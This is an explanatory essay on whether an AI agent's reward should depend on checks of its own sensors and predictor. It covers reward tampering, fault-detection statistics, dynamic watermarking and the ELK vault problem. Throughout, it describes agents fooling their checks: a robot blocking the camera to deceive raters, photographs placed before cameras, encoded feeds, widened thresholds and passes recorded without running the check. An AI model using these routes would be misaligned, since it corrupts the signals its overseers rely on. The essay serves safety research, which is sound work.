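# Should an AI's Reward Depend on Checks of Its Own Sensors and Predictions?

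## What it means to put a self-check into an agent's objective

A self-integrity check tests whether an AI system's sensors and predictions agree with one another or with an outside reference. One proposal in AI safety makes the system's reward depend on the result. The worry is that a system rewarded for what its sensors report can sometimes earn that reward by corrupting the sensors.

An agent takes in observations and chooses actions to maximise some number. In reinforcement learning that number is the reward, which the agent receives from outside at every step and tries to maximise in total over time. Other agents have no reward signal. They use a utility function, which scores whole courses of events, and pick the action with the highest expected score. "Objective" here means whatever the agent maximises, in either design. Most capable agents also contain a predictor, which forecasts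 observations or estimates the state of the world behind them. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) writes the predictor as $\rho(o \mid ha)$, the probability of observation $o$ after history $h$ and action $a$.

### The gap between the world and the readings

Designers nearly always want a result in the world, such as a parcel on the right doorstep, but the agent gets a number computed from sensor data. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call the first the intended reward and the second the observed reward. A reward process gathers the data and turns them into the number. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving.

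An agent's reward can diverge from its intended task even when every sensor works perfectly. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using a vision model's scores of camera frames as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened a different drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the task instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed. A physical arm showed the same pattern. The camera frames were accurate throughout, but the vision model gave high scores to an opening drawer even when it was the wrong one.

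In other cases, the sensor's view is misleading. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, from 2017, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an item but instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the item, so the people judging the footage thought it had grasped it. A self-integrity check is meant for cases like this. It helps little in the drawer case, because two cameras that both show the wrong drawer sliding open are both accurate.

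Tampering means changing the sensors, the predictor, the check or the reward process so that they no longer track what the designers meant them to track. As Everitt and colleagues observe, a robot that turns its head changes what its camera sees, and that is fine. But taping a picture to the lens is tampering because it breaks the link between the camera's readings and the task, even though the camera still works and accurately records whatever is in front of it.

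*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests narrowing the gap by computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of from raw observations. Such an agent gains nothing from putting a picture on its camera lens if its model includes the picture. But this approach depends on the model being accurate, which is a reason to test it.

### A crate, three sensors and three wirings

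For example, a warehouse robot might be rewarded when a crate is in the loading bay. Three sensors, cameras A and B and a floor scale, each read 1 for "crate" and 0 for "no crate". The reward $R$ is 1 when at least two of the three read 1. A predictor forecasts what each sensor should read, given what the robot has done and seen so far. A sensor's residual is the difference between its reading and the reading expected from the other sensors or the predictor.

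The simplest check fails whenever any residual is not zero. The check's output is called the verdict, which is pass or fail here but a score in other designs. A real scale measures weight in kilograms, and its reading will rarely match a prediction exactly, so a real check needs a tolerance. If the tolerance is tight, the check will sometimes fail when nothing is wrong, which is a false alarm. We write $F = 1$ for a fail and $F = 0$ for a pass, with $P = 1 - F$.

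A designer could send the verdict to a person or a separate monitoring program and leave the objective alone. There are three ways to put it into the objective. A penalty subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ when the check fails:

$$R - \lambda F$$

A gate pays the reward only on a pass:

$$R \times P$$

A constraint leaves the reward as it was and narrows the choice of action $a$ to those the agent expects to pass, up to some small tolerated chance of failure $\delta$:

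$$\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[R \mid a] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(P = 1 \mid a) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Now suppose dust settles on camera A, which reads 0 from then on, and the robot's predictor is updated to reflect this. Wiping the lens carries a time penalty of 0.1. Let $\lambda$ be 0.4.

| The robot's choice | Readings (A, B, scale) | No check | Penalty | Gate | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
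| Deliver the crate, ignore the lens | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | off limits |
| Wipe the lens, then deliver | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a check, the robot leaves the lens dirty because two readings out of three are enough. Each of the ways of putting the check into the objective makes wiping the lens the best choice.

The penalty, the gate and the constraint lead to different behaviour when repair greatly reduces the reward. Suppose fixing the camera requires a trip to the workshop that subtracts 0.5 from the reward. Under the penalty, the robot gets 0.5 if it makes the trip and 0.6 if it ignores the fault, so it carries on without fixing the camera. Under the gate or the constraint, it goes to the workshop. If nobody can repair the camera, the robot gets no reward for anything under the gate, stands idle under the constraint, and keeps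 moving crates for 0.6 each under the penalty. With $\lambda$ above 1, the penalised robot idles too. The three also differ when a fault is unexpected. If the dust falls without warning halfway through a delivery, the robot gets 0.6 under the penalty and 0 under the gate, but the full 1 under the constraint, because the constraint applies to what the robot expected when it chose.

If the camera is stuck at 1 instead, the readings are 1, 0, 0 while the bay is empty. The penalty then lowers the robot's reward by 0.4 at every step, but the gate doesn't lower it. Once the crate arrives, all three readings agree, so the check passes and the robot receives the full reward even though the camera is still faulty.

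The workshop case illustrates a general objection to penalties. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty turns a requirement into something the system can trade away, and that there may be no coefficient that fixes this. In their example, the task is to minimise $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit $\varepsilon$ that lies between 0 and 1. The right answer is $x = \arcsin \varepsilon$, but if the system minimises $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead, no value of $c$ gives this answer. Below $c = 1$ the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit. Above $c = 1$ it is at 0, which satisfies the limit but makes $\cos x$ as large as possible. They also argue that constraints are better for accountability, because loosening one means changing a stated level, which people can see, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient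 can pass for routine tuning. Their argument covers only non-negotiable requirements, and it is not obvious that a clean lens on one of two cameras is such a requirement.

Hibbard's 2015 design already used a gate. In it, humans assign value to the agent's history, so the agent might alter the humans to make them easier to please. To guard against this, the agent compares the value people placed on the same events before and after an action. If the action made people value those events more highly, the action's value becomes 0.

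*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent, graded version. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability $A$ that a language model's answer is genuine and not an exploit of the reward model. The language model then receives a reward of $R \times A^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ sets how sharply a low $A$ reduces the reward. On coding tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, 18.4% of solutions were gamed, compared with 56.9% under ordinary reinforcement learning, and the pass rate on held-out tests was slightly higher. The classifier is separate from the model being trained, so the agent is not quite checking itself, but the result of the check multiplies the reward in the same way.

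The dead-camera problem also occurs in practice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training language models, reports that reward hacking stopped when the model was rewarded for good behaviour only if its answer scored well on correctness. It also warns that if a task is so hard that almost every attempt scores near zero on correctness, that reward is withheld and the model learns nothing.

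### What the check compares with what

So far "the check" has meant any disagreement at all. It makes a difference which two things disagree.

The most familiar self-check compares one sensor with another, and its value depends on how differently the sensors can fail. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) tested which other signals could expose false successes among simulated robot episodes that the robot's own joint-based check had marked as successful. On a peg-insertion task, a detector that used joint velocities found 65% of the false successes, and one that used the camera image found 94%. On a task of passing a cube between two arms, a detector that used joint velocities alone found 97%. Bedi treats the joint figures as upper bounds because they depend on differences of about one part in a thousand, which noise in a real sensor would hide.

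Agreement among sensors can also be worthless. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a toy world very like the warehouse. Two cameras and a pressure plate watch a diamond, and a robot can push diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and an object of the right weight onto the plate. The readings then all agree even if the diamond is gone. The forum post *Checksum sensor alignment* proposes instructing a powerful AI to find the simplest actions that make nine sensors agree and one disagree. The idea is that the AI will then have hacked only the one that disagrees, and people can study how. That works if hacking nine sensors is harder than hacking one, which may not be true if all ten report through the same computer.

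Checking a sensor against a predictor can work with a single sensor, but it keeps detecting a fault only if the predictor forecasts what a working sensor would show. The forecast will then differ from a dusty camera's reading. Ordinary training on past readings instead produces a predictor of what this particular camera will show, which soon learns about the dust and predicts 0, so the residual disappears.

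The last option tests the predictor against another predictor or against its own earlier answers, without using the sensors. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an agent a belief $B$ about the reward it will observe and a belief $C$ about the reward its true goal would assign. If a chess-playing agent's reward sensor always reads 1, then $B(r = 1)$ is close to 1 in any position, while $C(r = 1)$ stays well below 1 unless the agent thinks the position is a win. The design uses the constraint wiring and permits only actions that keep $B$ and $C$ equal. For the warehouse robot, a test against earlier answers might compare the predictor's forecasts, made at 9:00 and 9:05, of the scale's reading at 9:10. A large change between the two with no event to explain it is suspicious, but the test can't detect a predictor that keeps giving the same wrong answer.

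### The case for and the case against

The argument for the proposal starts from the possibility that an agent has information its inspectors lack. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that predicts what cameras will show, and points out that it may have information about tampering that an inspector cannot see in the footage. The warehouse robot drives past camera A several times an hour and has a record of every knock it gave the mounting, so if anything in the building can detect that the lens is dirty, the robot probably can. Without a check in the objective, its reward for this delivery does not depend on using that information. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) goes further and argues that an embodied agent's model of the world must track the working order of its own sensors and the confidence of its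 own predictions, and must count a predicted loss of integrity as bad.

An agent can have some motive to maintain its sensors even without the check. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent which shares its sensors with the reward function has some reason to keep them informative, because it needs them to act. A far-sighted robot might wipe the lens unprompted, since it would lose its majority of working cameras if a second one failed. So the check adds most where redundant sensors hide the fault for now. It may also matter where the agent's own motive is not enough. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes an agent that alters a sensor so that the feed looks innocent to people but still carries, in encoded form, the information the agent needs.

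The argument against putting the check in the objective is Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target. Passing the check goes along with having sound sensors only as long as nobody is trying to pass. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, all of which could occur in the warehouse. The check may be a noisy measure of sensor health, so the highest scores are partly luck. Hard optimisation may push the robot into odd conditions, such as a pitch-dark bay, where agreement is not evidence of sound sensors. The robot may recalibrate the scale to match a faulty camera, so that the two agree but the camera is still faulty. Or it may deliberately try to produce a false pass.

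Two older examples suggest easy ways for an agent to pass a self-check. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider an idealised agent that earns utility for correct predictions and has a device that can rewrite its inputs. They argue that the agent will feed itself a predictable sequence and block out the real world, which would keep its residual at zero forever. The second example is Eurisko, a real program that Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to rewrite its own rules in search of discoveries. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, recounts that some mornings Lenat found it had begun to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and had then done nothing for the rest of the night. The bottom row of the table shows the warehouse equivalent, in which an idle robot with a dirty lens passes the check.

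Supporters can reply that an idle robot earns nothing, and that a robot has to fool several sensors at once to be rewarded for a crate that is not there. But two photographs of a crate and some sandbags on the scale produce readings of 1, 1, 1, which pass the check and earn full reward under every wiring. The check helps if faking the crate this way takes the robot more effort than wiping a lens and carrying a real one. Demski and Garrabrant consider a harder case, a reward box clever enough to punish attempts to modify it, and conclude that an agent which understands its situation will still have a motive to take control of the box.

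## What consistency tests can detect and what they miss

Adding a self-integrity check to an AI's objective can help only if the faults that matter change the check's result. Engineers have studied which faults they can detect by comparing readings since at least the 1970s, and they have exact answers for simple systems.

### From readings to a verdict

Suppose the warehouse's two cameras now report a distance instead of a yes or no: how far the crate stands from the bay door, in metres. Even with nothing wrong, each reading misses the true distance by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Subtracting one reading from the other cancels the true distance and leaves only the two errors. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the difference has a standard deviation of

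$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14 \text{ m}$$

A common threshold is three standard deviations, which here is 0.42 m. If the noise follows a bell curve, 0.27% of differences exceed the threshold by chance. At ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, two healthy cameras produce about 97 false alarms an hour. With the penalty of 0.4 from the warehouse example, the robot would lose the reward for 39 deliveries every hour because of noise.

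A wider threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more faults. The percentages below are the chance that a single check fails.

| Threshold | False alarms per hour | One camera 0.5 m out | One camera 2 m out | Both cameras 2 m out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations (0.42 m) | 97 | 70% | nearly 100% | 0.27% |
| 5 standard deviations (0.71 m) | 0.02 | 7% | nearly 100% | 0.00006% |

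With a threshold of five standard deviations, false alarms fall to one every two days, and a 2 m error in one camera still fails the check at once. Medium-sized errors are harder to catch. A single check has only a 7% chance of catching a 0.5 m error, but at ten checks a second, a lasting error of that size is caught within a second or two on average. A brief one will probably pass.

When both cameras are off by 2 m in the same direction, no threshold on the difference between their readings can detect the error. The difference is unchanged, so the check fails exactly as often as it does with accurate cameras, even though the robot's estimate of the crate's position is wrong by 2 m.

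With only one camera, the predictor's forecast replaces the second reading. Engineers call this analytical redundancy. *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method* (2022) applies the idea to an X-ray laser and points out that unmeasurable disturbances also change the residual. A useful residual therefore has to respond strongly to faults and weakly to disturbances.

### The chi-squared test

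With more than two readings, a standard method is to combine all the residuals into one score. Joerger and Pervan (2016), in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, set it out for satellite navigation receivers, which have to notice when a satellite is sending a bad signal. They write the readings as

$$z = Hx + v + f$$

Here $z$ is the list of $n$ readings, scaled so that each has noise of variance 1, and $x$ is the list of $m$ unknown quantities, such as the receiver's position. The matrix $H$ converts $x$ into the readings that perfect sensors would produce. The noise is $v$, and $f$ is the fault, which is zero for every healthy sensor.

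The receiver computes the least-squares estimate $\hat{x}$ from the readings, then sums the squares of the residuals $r = z - H\hat{x}$. With no fault, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with $n - m$ degrees of freedom, so the designer can choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and calculate the threshold from it. For the two cameras, the score is the difference divided by 0.14 m, then squared, and the three-sigma threshold becomes 9. A 2 m error in one camera adds about 200 to the score.

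There are $n - m$ spare readings. If there are none, some state always fits the readings perfectly, so the residuals are always zero. Joerger and Pervan note that a receiver using one satellite system needs four satellites to find its position, five to detect that one is faulty, and six to identify and exclude the faulty one. In the warehouse, the corresponding numbers of cameras are one, two and three.

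Adding sensors also makes it more likely that one of them is faulty. With more satellites, an aircraft whose receiver can only detect faults would have to abandon more landings. Excluding the suspected satellite avoids this, but Joerger and Pervan show that it raises the risk of an undetected dangerous error, since the receiver may exclude the wrong one.

### Errors that match another state of the world

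To run the test without knowing where the crate is, the designer needs a combination of readings in which the true state cancels. For two cameras it is the difference. In general it is a matrix $Q$, the parity matrix, chosen so that $QH = 0$. Multiplying the readings by it gives

$$Qz = QHx + Qv + Qf = Q(v + f)$$

Only noise and faults remain. The squared length of this vector is the chi-squared score.

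The same cancellation limits what the test can detect. If the fault has the form $f = Hc$ for some $c$, then $Qf = QHc = 0$, so the fault adds nothing to the residual. The readings are now $z = H(x + c) + v$, which is exactly what healthy sensors would produce, with the same noise, if the world were in state $x + c$. No statistical test on these readings alone can distinguish the two cases.

A third camera only partly solves this problem. Suppose cameras A and B both read 2 m too far and C is correct. The check detects an inconsistency, with a score far above any sensible threshold. But the residuals are the same as if A and B were correct and C read 2 m too near, because the two faults differ only by a 2 m shift in all three readings, which moving the crate would also produce. If a procedure drops one camera at a time and repeats the test, A and B will agree, and it will discard C, the only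 correct camera.

Knowing that one sensor is sound helps much more than adding another doubtful one. If C cannot be wrong, the shift $c$ must be zero, because any nonzero shift would also appear in C's reading. But if all the cameras can drift together, a consistency test cannot detect the shared drift, even with a thousand cameras.

Readings taken over time add information, because the world can only change in certain ways. Engineers call a system observable if its readings over a stretch of time determine its state. In the linear case, an observability matrix maps the state at the start of the stretch to the readings that should follow. *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026) describes the classical method of choosing a parity matrix that cancels the observability matrix. A sequence of errors still leaves no residual if it matches the readings that would have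 followed from a different starting state.

In the warehouse, a predictor can detect some faults that the two cameras share. A crate can't jump 2 m in a tenth of a second, so if both cameras shift at once, their readings depart from the forecast. The alarm may not last, because a predictor that updates from the cameras soon forecasts the shifted readings, as it did with the dusty lens. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) uses the term "strong" detectability only for lasting faults whose residual does not die away, and warns that others show up only during a short transient. An objective that penalises the agent for each failed check would then penalise it for only a second or two of a fault that lasts for months. If the cameras hang from one beam that sags slowly, there may be no transient at all. The remedy is to check the cameras against outside information,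 for example by parking the crate on a floor mark whose position people have measured.

### Dynamic watermarking

A recording of normal readings can pass all these tests. Before each attack on centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant in 2010, the Stuxnet worm recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, then replayed them in a loop while it damaged the machines. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) recounts the case and analyses a defence in which the controller adds a small random signal to its own commands and looks for the effect in the readings.

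Their simplest system has one state $x$, one command $u$ and a random disturbance $w$ with variance $\sigma_w^2$:

$$x[t+1] = a\,x[t] + b\,u[t] + w[t+1]$$

The controller receives only a report $z$ of $x$, which equals $x$ if the sensor is honest. Without a watermark, a dishonest sensor with access to the control rule can compute every command, because the commands depend only on its own reports. It can then simulate the equation with random numbers of its own and report the result. The controller cannot detect this, because those numbers could have been the real disturbance.

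With the watermark, the actuator adds a random number $e[t]$ with variance $\sigma_e^2$ to each command. The distribution may be public, but only the actuator has the actual values. It then runs two tests on the reports:

- Subtract everything the equation predicts, including the effect of the watermark. The remainder should have variance $\sigma_w^2$.
- Subtract everything except the effect of the watermark. The remainder should have variance $b^2\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_w^2$.

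Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if the reports pass both tests in the long run, the distortion $v$ that the sensor adds to the disturbance has zero average power. The reports can pass both tests only if $v$ is uncorrelated with the watermark. Because the sensor observes only the sum of the watermark's effect and the disturbance and can't separate them, a distortion uncorrelated with the watermark must also be uncorrelated with the disturbance. In the test that subtracts the watermark, such a distortion adds its variance to the remainder, so the reports fail unless that variance is zero. In the more general versions, the guarantee holds even if all the sensors are dishonest and cooperate with each other.

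The proof needs an honest actuator, a linear system whose equation the actuator knows, and communication that nobody can alter. It also covers only averages over infinite time, so it doesn't rule out a burst of false readings of any finite length, whose average power over infinite time is zero. Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues derive tests for finite stretches of data in *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019), assuming noise of limited size. In their simulated self-driving car, a failed test makes the controller switch from accurate sensors that an attacker can reach to less accurate ones that an attacker can't. With no attack, the test gives only a finite number of false alarms however long the car runs. The design assumes that the car has some sensors nobody can corrupt.

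In the warehouse, watermarking can reveal a replayed feed, but it still misses a constant offset, which matches another possible state of the world. The gap $d$ between report and truth follows $d[t+1] = a\,d[t] + v[t+1]$. Satchidanandan and Kumar show that this gap vanishes on average when $a$ lies strictly between −1 and 1, because old errors then die away. For a crate's position, $a = 1$, because the crate stays where it is until something moves it, so an existing error also persists. A camera that someone has knocked 2 m out of line still shows every small movement the watermark causes, so it passes the test.

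The watermark also disturbs the machine. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) notes that a stronger watermark is easier to find in the readings but makes control worse. The designer therefore has to choose how much performance to give up. *DynaMark* (2025) trains a controller for machine tools that adjusts the watermark's strength as it runs.

Recent work applies the method using learned predictors instead of equations. Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, simulated a camera-guided robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. A neural network compresses each image into 64 numbers and forecasts how they will change given the watermarked command. The detector adds up the forecast errors over time, so small errors can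 trigger an alarm if they persist. In 29 of 30 episodes with a replayed video feed, it raised the alarm after the replay began, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds; in the other, it had raised an alarm before the replay began. Without the watermark, it detected none of the 30 replays. It also gave false alarms in 6 of 30 normal episodes, which would be a serious problem if its output affected a reward.

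### Can an agent keep the secret from itself?

In all this work, the party that might falsify the readings is separate from the party that holds the secret. In a self-integrity check, they may be the same. If the warehouse robot's planning software draws the random numbers, or can read them from memory, then like the sensor that knows every command, it could compute the readings an untampered camera would have given, including the watermark. Passing the tests would therefore be no evidence that the camera is sound.

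A designer could hide the random signal from the planner by having a small circuit between the planner and the motors add it, and a separate program search the camera feed for it. The planner would then observe the signal only through the robot's motion, mixed with the effects of bumps and slipping wheels, which is about as much information as the theorem allows a dishonest sensor to have. But this protection depends on the signal being hard to separate from those other effects. Wheel encoders, which measure how far each wheel has turned, might let the robot recover the signal almost exactly. The arm in the study by Parameshwaran and colleagues receives its own joint positions and velocities as trusted inputs, which is harmless there because the simulated attacker is an outsider who can only replace the images.

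Even if the secret holds, the circuit and program that keep it are no longer part of the agent in any useful sense. They are an outside check, and someone may or may not feed its result into the reward. Such a check could still be useful, but the proof then supports separating the checker from the agent, not having the agent audit itself.

### The diamond in the vault

The 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues describes the same difficulty in systems whose equations are too complicated for anyone to write down. Its main example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. A learned model predicts future camera footage from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI searches for the sequence whose footage they would rate highest. Many of the sequences are too complicated for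 people to follow. A sequence that lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera may produce predicted footage that looks just as good as the footage from a sequence that stops the thief.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reduces the problem to two worlds that produce identical observations. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other it has been stolen and the camera hacked. This is the case $f = Hc$ without the linear algebra. To forecast the footage, though, the predictor had to work out that the camera would be hacked. Christiano and colleagues want to extract that information by training a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter may instead learn to give the answer a person would reach from the footage, which is correct in every case people can check but wrong when the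 camera has been hacked to hide a theft. Mechanistic anomaly detection, a later approach to the same problem, looks for unusual computation inside the predictor.

The obvious alternative is to add more sensors. Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent ones but would not rely on them, because the approach may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system and because needing ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is an unstable position. In his follow-up post for ARC, Christiano describes a situation in which each of several versions of the idea would fail.

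One version keeps some sensors out of the predictor's training and shows their readings only to people. Christiano worries that the AI may infer that these sensors exist, either by noticing them or from what it has learned about how people behave. It needn't be certain, since it can allow for any sensor that might be there. People control the training data and can install the new sensors after training ends. This should work against a system with a narrow view of the world, but it is a less convincing defense against one that has learned the general fact that people hide cameras.

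Another version trains the predictor to forecast what any described sensor would show, including sensors nobody has built. All the training examples come from real sensors, so the forecasts for imaginary ones may be meaningless. Also, if the AI finds and alters every sensor in the building, the accurate forecast for an imaginary sensor there is the altered reading. Christiano adds an extreme case in which tiny machines have replaced everything in the room with copies that respond correctly to almost any test, so that when somebody breaks an egg, the machines produce the cracking sound and the yolk.

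One of the contest's prize winners disputes this in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*. The winner argues that a separate AI could write building instructions for each sensor, and people could test the designs offline. Good coverage seems possible because there are finitely many kinds of physical signal. And a small enough sensor should detect the tiny machines before they are all active and have reached it. This reply is strong in the egg case. It is weaker against an AI that looks for sensors and alters them, because wide coverage doesn't help if the AI can reach every sensor.

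People could also investigate afterwards, for instance by having another AI design an X-ray machine to show whether the room is empty. This fails if the original AI has corrupted the instruments that record the result or the machinery that carries out the experiment. Using the original AI's own sensors and motors looks safer, because it needs them too. But it could still use the encoded-feed trick, and Christiano points out that it may have built other tools by then, so it may no longer need the originals.

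An experiment can also create the evidence it is looking for. If a second AI can make any room look suspicious by tampering with it, a suspicious result isn't evidence of earlier tampering. Counting only short experiments solves this if revealing old tampering takes fewer steps than faking it, but that isn't always true. Christiano gives a numerical counterexample in which tampering that takes $10N + 100$ steps needs $N$ steps to undo. Tampering that took 200 steps can be undone in 10, far fewer than the roughly 100 needed to tamper from scratch, so a short experiment can detect it. Tampering that took 1,100 steps needs 100 to undo, about as many as tampering from scratch. Beyond that length, the most thoroughly corrupted rooms look cleaner than untouched ones.

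The last idea Christiano considers is to learn from botched attempts at tampering. A plan that puts a perfect fake image on the camera may resemble plans that put an obviously wrong image there, and people could recognise this kind of plan. But the successful plan may not closely resemble any botched ones. In Christiano's extreme example, the AI first installs a device that cuts its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing any one of those actions cuts the power and prevents the tampering, so there is no botched version to study.

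Christiano claims that these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. The contest rules take the same worst-case approach, and one of the conditions a proposal must survive is that no later action would reveal the tampering. Under that condition, sensors and experiments fail by assumption. A warehouse robot with an arm and a few cameras is far from meeting it, and a floor scale on a separate circuit, or a person who walks over to look, would settle most doubts. The counterexamples are reasons not to rely on such measures for a system that can find the circuit or deceive the person.

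The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. Its summary groups about 90% of the proposals into main families and gives a counterexample to each. One family tests whether the reporter answers consistently across similar cases, instead of comparing sensors. For example, a thief might raise a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until the movement fits between two frames. A truthful reporter would give nearly the same answer each time, but one that imitates a person watching the footage would abruptly change its answer when the screen became too fast to see, so a penalty on sudden changes would expose it. However, "similar" is hard to define. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the stored text but makes it describe a very different world. A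 truthful reporter would then change its answer sharply and could be penalized for it.

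## How the check changes what the agent has reason to do

If a check's result affects the reward, the agent may have a reason to change anything that affects the result. Some of these changes are repairs and others are tampering. A causal diagram can show which parts of a system the agent might have reason to influence. Whether repair or tampering yields more reward depends on the system's probabilities and reward values.

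### The path test

A causal influence diagram shows what can affect what in a decision problem. In the diagrams Everitt and colleagues use to study reward tampering, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from $X$ to $Y$ means that $X$ can affect $Y$. A dotted arrow from $X$ to a decision means that the agent knows $X$ when it decides.

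An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. Effects travel only along arrows, so influencing $X$ can be an instrumental goal only if $X$ lies on a directed path from a decision to the reward:

$$\text{decision} \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to \text{reward}$$

The path must run from the agent's actions to the outcome and from the outcome to the agent's reward. A chess program would gain if its opponent resigned at once, but this doesn't affect how it plays if no move can make the opponent resign, as Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. A warehouse robot can scuff the floor paint, but it has no reason to do so if the paint never affects its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies the same test to intention, showing that an agent can cause an outcome intentionally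 only if the outcome lies on such a path.

A path shows that an incentive is possible, not that it exists, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define when the incentive is really there. Take the agent's best plan, with reward $U$. Now imagine that $X$ alone takes the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, while the rest of the plan goes ahead unchanged, and call the resulting reward $U_{X_d}$. The agent has an incentive to influence $X$ if, for every best plan, some $d$ gives

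$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

where both expectations use what the agent knows when it decides. They prove that a diagram without a path through $X$ never produces this incentive, whatever the numbers, and that a diagram with one produces it for at least some numbers.

Without a check, the best plan for the robot with dust on camera A is to leave the lens dirty, which earns 1. The robot would still earn 1 if the lens were clean and nothing else changed, so it has no incentive to influence the lens, even though a path runs from its decision through the lens and camera A's reading to the reward. With the penalty of 0.4, the best plan is to wipe the lens and deliver the crate, which earns 0.9. If the lens were dirty but the robot had still spent the time wiping it, the robot would earn $1 - 0.1 - 0.4 = 0.5$. The penalty therefore creates an incentive to influence the lens, as the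 designer wanted.

### Fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues apply the path test to input tampering, in which the agent corrupts the information that the reward function receives. They write the observation at time $t$ as

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the sensors turn that state into an observation. Tampering pushes $\Theta^O_t$ outside the range that the designers intended. The path that makes this a possible goal runs from the agent's first action to its next reward:

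$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

The example is a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds around. Its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. It can see only four nearby tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each time it steps on one special tile, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays there wherever it goes, like a picture taped over part of a camera lens. A fifth step on the tile would clear all the fake diamonds. The agent gets the highest reward by collecting four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The grid contains only one real diamond, so doing the task as intended gives a lower reward.

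Their Claim 6 is that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function. They write "may" because the diagram alone can show only that such a goal is possible. In this grid, the rewards make tampering the best plan.

Suppose a designer adds a check that compares each view with the previous one, allowing for the agent's own movement. A taped picture moves with the agent, unlike a real diamond, so a single picture fails the check as soon as the agent takes a step. But with four pictures, every visible tile shows a diamond both before and after the step, and the check passes. If failing the check reduced the reward, the agent would lose some reward while it put the pictures up and none afterwards. A check with a longer memory could still detect the pictures, since the agent has already seen some of those tiles empty.

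### Adding the check to the diagram

Before the warehouse robot has a check, its predictor affects the reward only through the robot's later decisions. Everitt and colleagues give a rule for this situation. If every path from something to the reward passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence that thing is to make it more informative. The earlier paper *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that uses a fitness tracker's step count to recommend how many calories a person should eat. The system would benefit from a firmware upgrade that made the count more accurate. Similarly, a robot without a check has reason to make its predictor more accurate and no reason to make it worse.

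With the check in place, the sensor readings, the predictor's forecast, the threshold and any reference data affect the verdict, which affects the reward. If the robot can alter any of these, it may have reason to do so, whether that makes the check more or less reliable.

| What the robot might influence | A sound change | A change that only produces a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Wipe the dusty lens | Put matching photographs in front of both cameras |
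| Predictor | Train it on readings from sound cameras | Train it to expect the dusty camera's 0 |
| Threshold | Set it from the measured noise | Widen it until nothing fails |
| Reference data | Measure the floor mark again | Copy the mark's position from the faulty camera |
| Verdict | Restart a check that has crashed | Record a pass without running the check |

The predictor now affects the reward through the check as well as through the robot's decisions, so improving its accuracy is no longer the agent's only reason to change it. A check meant to protect the predictor can therefore give the agent its first reason to corrupt it. The same is true of any sensor that the robot used only for navigation until the designer included it in the check.

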